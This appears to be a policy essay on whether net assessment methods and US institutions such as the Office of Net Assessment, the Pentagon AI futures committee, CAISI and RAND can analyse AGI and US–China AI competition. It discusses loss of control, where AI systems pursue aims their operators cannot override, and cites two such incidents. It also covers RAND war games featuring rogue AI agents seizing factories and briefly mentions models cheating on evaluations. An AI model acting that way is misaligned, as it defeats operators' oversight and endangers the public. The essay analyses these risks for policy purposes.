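| Readers in more than one institution | Moderate | Weak |
| Permanent officials as patrons | Weak, since it rests on Singapore | Weak |
| Direct access to a minister | None, and it may add to the danger | Some, but it depends on the minister |

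The second row suggests the most practical improvement. A foresight unit will be safer if some regular decision can't go ahead without its paper. For example, a law could require a minister to attach an independent long-range assessment, with a written reply, to any order for equipment that will stay in service for more than 25 years. Officials would then have a reason to keep the unit open, but also to press it for convenient answers, so it would need control over its own conclusions. It could also end up spending all its time on procurement. Limiting that work to perhaps half its staff time would leave room for subjects no one had asked about.

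A separate budget line and a minimum number of staff would fill the gap that Hegseth found in the testing law. No body described here had both, so the case for them is based on what went wrong without them. Congress could still add a budget line to section 904. A Secretary could fill the posts with unsuitable people, but Congress would be able to see it.

None of these protections would show whether a unit deserved them. To check, its staff could keep a simple log. Before delivering a study, they would record what its reader intends to do, and a year later they would record what the reader did. The Finnish government's yearly account of the committee's resolutions already provides half of such a record. A secret office could keep its log secret and let a few cleared legislators read it. If ten years of entries showed no changed decisions, the minister would have a good reason to close the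 unit, and a better reason than most ministers have given for such closures.

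## Can net assessment methods handle transformative AI?

Protecting a long-range office makes sense only if its methods suit its subject. Net assessment developed through the study of Soviet tanks, ships and bombers. Analysts could assume that the rivals were states, their forces could be counted, important trends ran for decades and each side owned its technology. Advanced AI weakens all of these assumptions. Andrew Marshall's questions still work fairly well, but his timetable and two-sided comparisons need to change.

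### States, companies and machines

In the Cold War, the Soviet and US navies owned their submarines. The most capable American AI models belong to private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete for customers and staff. The Pentagon can use these models only on terms the companies accept. The bank JPMorganChase calls AI competition "fundamentally a two-country race", which fairly describes the contest over chips and electricity but is less accurate for models, where a few companies hold the American lead.

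This makes the American half of the comparison harder to write. The Office of Net Assessment's charter let its director obtain reports from the rest of the department, but not a company's unreleased test results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many players in RAND's AGI crisis games thought the government might need partnerships with AI companies just to understand a dangerous model, because AI talent is concentrated in the private sector.

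Marshall's advice to study a rival's bureaucracies is still useful. An analyst of AI can study companies the same way, asking which need government contracts, which need chips, and which would give a model away to win users.

Counting is a harder problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Suppose a country has a million suitable chips and each running copy of a model needs ten, so the country can run 100,000 copies. If engineers get the same model to run on five chips, the country can run 200,000 copies the next day without building anything a satellite could photograph. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, so a comparison of the models on sale may miss the most important ones.

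Rendall and colleagues warn that rival governments are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead, and that two countries might go to war because each expects to win. This makes a good assessment more valuable but also harder to produce.

Ownership is also less secure with AI models. Unlike capturing a tank, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives a country the whole capability without taking it from the original owner. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights.

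An AI system might also act against its owner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy and pursuing aims that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. It cites two recent incidents as examples. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on one. The other happened during a model evaluation, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was working with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to deal with the incident.

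Two incidents are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. But if operators can lose control of an AI system, a country cannot necessarily rely on all the AI capability it has. Cold War analysts worried about whether Soviet missiles would work, but they never had to consider whether a missile might pursue goals of its own.

### The problem of pace

The subjects Marshall studied, such as the Soviet defence burden and China's missile force, changed slowly, so a study that took a year to write was still roughly accurate when the Secretary read it.

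*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It tested 20 models on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. A model scored 2 if it matched the best human expert with half the computing time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

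At that rate, the figure would double four times during a twelve-month study, a sixteenfold increase. If the analysts wrote 2.3 in their first chapter, the correct figure would be about 37 when they finished. The table shows the same calculation for other doubling times from Jaffe and Sherburn.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth during a three-month study | Growth during a twelve-month study |
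|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in choosing experiments, best estimate | 3.0 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| The same, fast end of the 95% range | 1.7 months | 3.4 times | 133 times |
| The same, slow end of the 95% range | 5.0 months | 1.5 times | 5.3 times |
| Quality of the final result, however long it took | 14.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

One measure on eight tasks is not enough to support the whole argument. The range from 5 to 133 is so wide that the 16 is only a rough guide. The fast trend also covers less than a year, and before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months. The quality of the models' final results has shown no acceleration, and many readers will care more about that quality than about the computing time used.

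The tasks were also easier to judge than most real research, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by at least half, but with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. In a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a wholly new idea.

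Anthropic built a different test of research judgement, in which models compare proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the test's 92 answers only about 77% of the time, so experts don't fully agree on what good judgement is.

Some of the errors may run the other way. A run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's attempt, and a larger budget might have given better results. But the biggest gap in the argument is that choosing AI experiments well is not the same as having economic or military power. For example, a model that is 16 times as efficient at research won't increase a navy's ability to sink submarines by the same factor.

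Still, even the slowest rate in the table is awkward for an office that took six to eight years over a full net assessment. Something that doubles every 14.6 months grows about thirtyfold in six years. (Something that doubles every three months would grow almost 17 millionfold, which is a good reason to think the fast trend will end long before then.)

Other parts of the contest still change slowly. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and armed forces take years to reorganise. Analysts could cover these subjects in a long study and put the fast-moving figures in a short memo with an expiry date.

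### A short assessment of the United States and China

Even a basic comparison of American and Chinese models depends on the measure used. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between them had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). But Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

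Much of the difference comes from what each measures. The Stanford figure uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The scale has no natural zero, so the 2.7% lead that newspapers reported means little. As with chess ratings, a lead of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Most of those people are not testing whether the models can break into a defended network.

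The table combines these figures with others from the AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026), The Next Web and Rogelberg (2026) reported them.

| Measure | United States | China | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Arena score, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | Shows what users prefer |
| Overall capability since 2023 | Always ahead | Seven months behind on average | Leaves out secret models |
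| Top models in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Treats them all as equal |
| AI data centres | 5,427 | Less than a tenth as many | Ignores their size |
| Private AI investment | 23 times China's | A twenty-third of America's | Leaves out state spending |
| Industrial robots installed | Behind | Ahead | Many robots use little advanced AI |

The American advantage in computing is large, but Caixin Global notes that the advanced chips in American data centres depend entirely on factories in Taiwan. The United States' greatest strength in AI therefore depends on an island that China claims and might blockade, a serious weakness that a ranking of models would not show.

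Adoption is the other main asymmetry. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could become much more productive by putting AI into its leading industries, even with worse models and chips. Suppose American forces take 24 months to put a new model into wide use and Chinese forces take 12. If China gets an equally good model seven months after the United States, it will still finish in month 19, five months ahead. A proper assessment would need to measure those adoption times, because the number of factory robots is a poor proxy for them.

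Security determines how long any lead lasts. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese. A rival that stole a leading model would eliminate even that delay, but would still need enough chips to run it.

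An analyst also has to consider how Beijing sees the contest. Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is less definite. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy, finds some truth in each, and concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not the main goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the United States and China as "locked in a contest" over AI while following different national strategies.

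The evidence gives fairly clear answers to Marshall's four questions. The United States has a moderate problem, since it still leads China in models and has far more computing power. The problem seems to be getting worse. In 2023 the American lead on major benchmarks was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The underlying causes include China's large supply of skilled people, its emphasis on practical use, and the ease of copying software.

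This diagnosis suggests that Americans should worry less about who releases the next model and more about Taiwan, theft and slow adoption. It also suggests that China may not be competing for the same goal as many Americans.

### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose the United States scores 100 on some overall measure of strength and China scores 90. An AI accident spreads through the networks of both countries and lowers each score by 50. The American lead is still 10, so an analyst who looked only at the difference would find no change.

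The most serious fault in the assessment above is that it omits loss of control. It covers chips, models and robots, but none of its rows would get worse if both countries became less able to control their AI systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that there is little history to show whether conflict makes loss of control more likely. Analysts may therefore leave this danger out because they can't put a number on it, although they would never leave out an enemy's secret weapon for that reason.

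A comparison also misses dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. *Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026) proposes measuring the absolute risk from Chinese AI, whatever lead American companies have. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter much that a better American model exists, though a seven-month lead would give the United States about that long to prepare.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers one way to include accidents in a comparison of rivals. He argues that accidents will be normal when companies put unpredictable AI agents into complicated systems, and that countries should therefore compete on the benefits left after subtracting the damage. For example, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents ends up with 60, which is less than the 70 left to a slower rival that gains 80 and loses 10.

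This argument should appeal to a Secretary who cares mainly about beating China, because it presents resilience as a source of strength. It is weaker for a disaster that no country could survive alone. Jackson discusses accidents that spread between countries and industries, but national resilience is of limited use if the worst accident begins in another country's laboratory.

### RAND's crisis games

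War games can include what a table of strengths leaves out, because the scenario's writer can add a third player. RAND's AGI games last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's senior security advisers. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 of these games with nine scenarios by late 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

The Robot Insurgency game begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it and have started taking over factories.

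In four runs during 2025, the players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a much faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would help in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

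Some players asked for a psychological analysis of the rogue AI's intentions. Net assessment has a similar step, in which analysts try to reason as the rival would. But Marshall could learn Soviet habits from decades of budgets, speeches and deployments, and a new AI system would have no comparable history.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a more traditional contest. China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then asks for government help because it thinks it has already built AGI. In six runs, players who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

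The players had received the same briefing but disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and about how dangerous AGI would be to everyone. Better figures on Chinese computing would therefore not have settled their disagreement. A useful assessment would have to examine both questions before comparing the two countries.

These games are good for finding questions, but they are weak evidence of what would really happen. RAND's staff chose to make a rogue AI the attacker, so the game is not evidence of how likely a rogue AI is. In one of the four runs, only one of the 12 players took part as a current or former government official, and nine were junior analysts.

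Other exercises have involved more officials and different dangers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France worked through a crisis where criminals exploit a government-backed model. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a biological threat and lists better early warning among useful capabilities. Canada's Privy Council Office helped to host a day of scenarios in 2025, after which CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to start assessing the most difficult cases now. In many of these exercises, the main threat was not another state's armed forces.

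### Models of the contest

RAND has also published studies closer to Marshall's interest in long-term trends. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies to find out when an early lead in AGI would last. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, adoption and hardware. A lead fades if the follower can copy quickly enough, but grows if using AI produces enough money and data to improve the leader's AI further.

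Suppose one economy leads another by 10 points. If the follower closes a fifth of the gap each year by copying, the lead falls to 8 points after one year and about 1 after ten. If the leader's profits instead widen the gap by a fifth each year, the lead grows to 12 points after one year and about 62 after ten. An assessor who looked only at the first year would see a difference of 4 points between the two cases. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch what is driving the gap as well as its size, and to act early, since the follower is less likely to catch up once the gap is wide.

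The model is a good use of Marshall's questions about trends and causes. But it assumes that AGI systems work reliably and leaves out misuse and loss of control, so its results apply only to a world that has already avoided those dangers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how much difference a shared danger makes. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. The numbers below are a simplified example, not Root's own. In the second row, both countries lose 2 points if either chooses sabotage, because sabotage makes a disaster more likely.

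| | Both cooperate | Only one sabotages | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 each | 4 for the saboteur, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Shared danger costs both 2 | 3 each | 2 for the saboteur, −2 for the other | −1 each |

Without the shared danger, sabotage is always the better choice, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. With the danger, a country that expects cooperation should cooperate, because 3 is better than 2, but a country that expects sabotage should still choose sabotage, because −1 is better than −2. The outcome then depends on what each government believes about the other, which net assessment is supposed to be good at finding out.

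Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whichever country gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks. A practical advantage is that the United States could do most of this without China's agreement.

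### Does the method turn AI into a race?

Critics of the race frame think comparing countries' progress is itself harmful. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), politicians have come to treat AI as a zero-sum contest in which avoiding regulation is a patriotic duty. It cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. Supporters of the ban warned that China would win without it. Rendall and colleagues accept that being overtaken and war are both real dangers, but argue that a race adds the danger of losing control of AI altogether. They think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start.

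Net assessment is open to the criticism that it focuses too much on rivals, because of its customers as well as its methods. A Defense Secretary's job is to protect the United States from its rivals, so an office that works for the Secretary will usually start with them. A CNAS study lists loss of control among five ways that AGI could affect the balance of power, but this treats a possible disaster for everyone mainly as something that might help one country against another. The study also recommends both talking to China about AGI and preparing to steal China's AGI technology if China builds it first. Both may be sensible, but Chinese officials are likely to take the talks less seriously if they learn about the plans to steal.

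Competitive strategies carry a more specific risk. American supporters of the B-1 bomber wanted the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence, which could not attack the United States. An American move that frightened China into spending more on AI might lead Chinese companies to skip safety tests. A competitive strategy for AI would need to push China towards something harmless, such as protecting its own networks, and few moves seem likely to do that reliably.

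The method's defenders also have good arguments. Net assessment doesn't require a race. Marshall wanted a diagnosis before anyone chose a remedy, and a diagnosis can show that a contest is not worth entering. The US–China assessment above gives critics of racing some support, because considering the contest from Beijing's perspective casts doubt on whether China is sprinting towards AGI. Analysts who study the rival's motives may also notice when a government wants prestige more than military advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that finds this motive in the Cold War space race and suggests that it may apply to AI.

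Careful comparison could make a race less dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND, includes conflicting views on whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If the uncertainty is the greater danger, governments that know more about each other's progress are less likely to panic. But this helps only if both governments have good assessments and believe them. A secret paper that persuades the Secretary that China is two months from AGI could itself cause panic.

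On balance, the method is worth adapting, because correcting its faults would be easier than replacing its strengths. Analysts could add a row for dangers that both countries share and another for how reliably each owner controls its AI systems. They could treat the leading companies as players with their own aims, and write down what each government would probably do after reading the paper. They would also have to put the shared dangers on the first page, because the Secretary will probably remember only the ranking of the two countries if that page contains nothing else.

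## Could a long-range assessment office carry AGI analysis?

An office that adapts its method to AI will still fail if it can't get the right information or reach anyone who can act on its findings. A small long-range office could probably interpret evidence about AGI well, but it would have to get most of that evidence from other people.

### What the work requires

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent Pete Hegseth a letter with questions about AI and China. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress accelerates sharply, whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China was close (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

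To answer him, an analyst would start with the American companies, because they are furthest ahead. The analyst would need to test the companies' unreleased models and see their internal figures on how much AI speeds up their research. Technically skilled colleagues would have to judge whether the companies are interpreting those figures correctly. Assessing the Chinese side would require secret intelligence. Banks wondered, for example, whether power use, cooling and chip shipments could reveal a hidden data centre.

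The answer would have to arrive within weeks, because AI models' efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled about every three months. It might also be unwelcome, for example if the analyst concluded that an American company is more likely to lose control of its models than China is to overtake it, or that the Pentagon should delay a system the Secretary has publicly praised.

Finally, the reader has to be able to act on the analysis. A Defense Secretary can change what the armed forces buy and how they protect their networks, but has much less power over how a private company trains its models. The President can direct more of the government, and Congress can change the law.

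The American candidates for AGI analysis are a restored Office of Net Assessment, a new Pentagon committee on the future of AI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, federally funded research centres such as those RAND runs, and a new long-range unit at the National Intelligence Council. Britain's AI Security Institute is the other government testing body. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

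| Body | Unreleased models and company data | Technical staff | Secret intelligence | Results within weeks | Freedom to give bad news | Reader able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored Office of Net Assessment | No known access | Probably few | Yes | Memos only | Doubtful since 2025 | The Secretary, if interested |
| Pentagon AI futures committee | Only through members | None of its own | Yes | No | Weak | Yes, its own members |
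| US testing centre | Yes, while companies agree | Yes, on a small budget | Some | Yes | Doubtful | Limited |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, while companies agree | Yes | Some | Yes | Fairly good | Ministers with little power over American companies |
| Federally funded research centres | By arrangement | Yes | Yes, for cleared staff | Sometimes | Moderate | Only through a sponsor |
| Intelligence council unit | No | Probably few | Yes, the best access | Yes | Weak since 2025 | The President, through the intelligence director |

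None of these institutions meets all six requirements. The testing bodies have access to the models, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have classified information, and powerful people read their work.

### The AI futures committee

Senator Mike Rounds proposed the Pentagon committee in July 2025 in a U.S. Senate (2025) bill that called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress put it into the annual defence act that December as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, with duties that still included AGI.

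The full provision is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Hegseth had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the law names 11 other posts, including the second-in-command of each armed service, the heads of acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief AI officer. The law doesn't name the under secretary for policy, whose staff draft the department's strategy, or the director of net assessment, though Hegseth could add either.

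The committee has six duties. One is to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. Two concern where rivals' use of AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and how to defend against that use. The other three concern how the Pentagon should adopt and control advanced AI, and how the technology would affect American commanders and networks. Together these duties come close to a net assessment of AGI, but Congress gave them to a committee whose members are very busy rather than to the office responsible for net assessments.

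The law gives the committee no staff or budget, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary from the think tank LawAI. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so they calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. If each meeting lasts two hours, members will have little more than an hour for each duty. Basumallik and colleagues fear that members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later.

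They found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of public signs is only weak evidence that Hegseth ignored the deadline. The committee's report will be a better test, because the Deputy Secretary has to publish the unclassified part. When the report is due, the committee will have 11 months left before the law ends it on 31 December 2027.

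Its members would also be judging their own programmes. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary moved the chief AI officer under the head of research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The head of research, Emil Michael, and the chief AI officer, who spreads AI through the department, both sit on the committee. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth told them that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) The committee could still recommend slowing down, but its members would have to contradict the Secretary they work for.

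The committee would be much better suited to reading AGI analysis than to writing it. Its members control budgets, forces and purchases, and could change all three if a paper persuaded them.

### The testing institutes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The American testing centre, which has had several names, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the Pentagon's chief AI office became the "Super Intelligence Office" with no change of mission (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). This complicates writing about AGI, because the official name for an ordinary chatbot is now the term researchers use for a machine far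 more capable than people.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. ExecutiveGov reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Companies often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. No long-range assessment office is known to have had this kind of access.

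Part of the centre's mandate already resembles net assessment. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks comparing American and adversary systems and assessing "the state of international SI competition". However, the centre's national security tests have to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That rule is sensible for testers, who can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but an assessment of AGI is largely about such models.

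The centre is also in poor condition. It receives $10 million a year, no more than the lowest estimate of the old Office of Net Assessment's cost. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

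Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money, and both could happen. A bill to write the centre into law passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would not by itself protect the staff or the findings, however.

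Britain's institute has about eight times as much money, roughly $80 million a year. It publishes results that its partners may not like, such as its December finding that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated network. It could supply excellent evidence to an assessment office. But the leading companies are American, so the British government can do little if one withdraws its cooperation.

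### The Office of Net Assessment and the alternatives

If Hegseth wanted the restored Office of Net Assessment to study AGI, it could get some evidence most quickly from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. A June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a central role in a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to leading models, as Breaking Defense reported in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). It also gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

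Because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, the director of net assessment could have asked for these results under the old charter, which let the director obtain reports from the rest of the department. It is unclear whether the head of the downgraded office can do so. The results would also cover only part of the subject, because a model's skill at breaking into networks doesn't show whether its makers can control it. Outsiders can't check what else the agencies test for. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

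Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. They can hire engineers and economists, give them security clearances and keep them on a subject for years. RAND has already produced crisis games and an economic model about AGI. But a research centre depends on a sponsor to fund its government work and pass on the results. In a March 2025 memo, Hegseth ended all of the Office of Net Assessment's contracts.

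A new intelligence council unit would have the best information on China. It might also have an interested reader in Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice chair and will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

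However, intelligence agencies mostly study foreign targets, so the unit would know least about the most advanced models, which are American. Its independence would be doubtful too, since Clayton's predecessor abolished the last such unit after disliking its draft.

### Would the question survive without a small independent office?

Supporters of a small independent office argue that everybody else who understands AI has something to sell, deploy or defend. The Pentagon's AI staff, for example, are focused on deployment. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to scale it to more than three million users. They have little time to ask whether AGI would make the department's plans obsolete. The testers at CAISSI have to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and the members of the futures committee have armed services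 to run. An office with no programme and no daily business could keep working on AGI even when nobody senior wanted to hear about it.

The best reply is that the question has survived elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the Office of Net Assessment studied AGI in half a century of unusual freedom, but a panel of scientists did so for the Pentagon in 2017, RAND does so now, and two senators have pressed Hegseth's department to do it. Officials worry about it as well. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026), DiMolfetta reported on a survey in which dozens of them put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of all the respondents had worked in the Defense Department. (People who answer such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.)

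The reply is right about the question but does little to answer it. An official may put the risk at 10% in a survey and still leave the number out of a paper for a Secretary who wants to move faster. Independence would be most useful here because it lets analysts write down what many of their colleagues already think.

### Is the subject too fast and technical for generalists?

A generalist who reads that a model scored 90% on a test can't tell whether it solved the problems or found a way to cheat. This is a real danger, and NIST has a research post on models cheating in evaluations. By the time someone has explained the score, the company may have released a better model. On this view, a dozen historians and strategists would spend their time summarising work they couldn't check, and the government should give the money to the testers instead.

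Marshall's staff faced a milder version of this problem. They did not design ships, but Marshall found serious faults in the Navy's 1974 comparison of the American and Soviet fleets, partly by asking how the Soviets would respond. Analysts of AI also need to ask how rivals would respond. Engineers can test whether a model can break into a network, but their training gives them little help in predicting whether Chinese leaders would treat a secret American AGI project as a reason to attack Taiwan.

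Generalists could do the second job but not the first, and an office of only generalists would not know which test results to distrust. The office would need perhaps three or four people who had recently built or tested advanced models. They would be hard to hire, because AI companies pay several times what the government does, and hard to keep up to date. Borrowing them from a testing institute for a year at a time might solve both problems.

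### Is a defence ministry the wrong home?

Critics of putting AGI analysis in a defence ministry have good evidence in the wording of the AI futures committee's duties. The law mentions risk, human control and misuse, but in connection with the Pentagon's own systems or an adversary's. None of the six duties clearly covers an American company losing control of a model that the Pentagon doesn't use. Banks's letter is narrower still, because all six areas of study it suggests involve China. His questions are good, but a committee could answer them all and still miss a disaster that began at a company in California.

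Defenders of putting AGI analysis in a defence ministry can reply that no other home is neutral. NIST also has to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards and guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, so its testing centre must consider a rival and an industry. Defence ministries will study AI weapons whatever anyone else does, and they have the money, the secret intelligence and the power to act on what they find. Excluding them from AGI analysis could leave the people who control the weapons less informed about the dangers.

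On balance, the critics are right that AGI analysis should not be done only in a defence ministry. A defence ministry is a good place to compare American and Chinese military uses of AI, but analysis of loss of control, mass unemployment and the power of private companies needs to go to someone with authority over the whole government.

The Super Intelligence Force has that kind of reader, since it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has also asked the President's science advisers for a report that will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), a subject the Pentagon committee could miss. But it has no budget or basis in law. Its 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due. If it then becomes inactive, the President's staff will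 have two reports but nobody assigned to update them.

### Combinations, and how they could fail

The most promising arrangement is for a testing institute to supply evidence to an assessment office. The institute would test a new model and send the office a short account of what the model can do, what the testers didn't check and how sure they are. The office would add intelligence on rivals, work out how each government might react and send a two-page memo to the Secretary and the White House.

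The office might receive test results too late. Under the June executive order, companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Even with the full 30 days, if the tests take 20 days and officials need another 14 to clear the results for sharing, the office will receive them four days after the release. The testers' caveats might also be lost along the way, which could lead the office to assume that a danger nobody tested for doesn't exist.

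Worse, the companies could stop cooperating. The centre's access to their models depends on voluntary agreements, and a company may be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if the results go to people who study how to fight China. This is plausible, given that the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over contract terms in February 2026. Congress could make access compulsory. The institute could also share its conclusions without the companies' data, but then the office would be less able to check those conclusions.

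Britain could try the same combination more easily, because it has a well-funded testing institute and a Ministry of Defence office of about thirty people for net assessment and challenge. The *Global Strategic Trends* team could also use the institute's results. But the institute and the assessment office report to different ministers, so the likely failure is that their staff exchange papers and neither ministry changes anything.

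The Pentagon could instead make the Office of Net Assessment the staff of the AI futures committee. This would give the committee the analysts it lacks and the office a deadline and 13 powerful readers. But those readers run the programmes the office would be assessing, and they would probably want to approve the draft. The office would also lose its new role at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends the committee's legal basis, which expires then.

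Finally, the government could divide the subject according to what each institution does best, with the intelligence council studying Chinese AI, CAISI studying American models and RAND studying what might happen between the two countries. However, the intelligence agencies and the armed services divided the Soviet problem in much the same way before 1973, and Marshall's office existed because nobody was combining their work.
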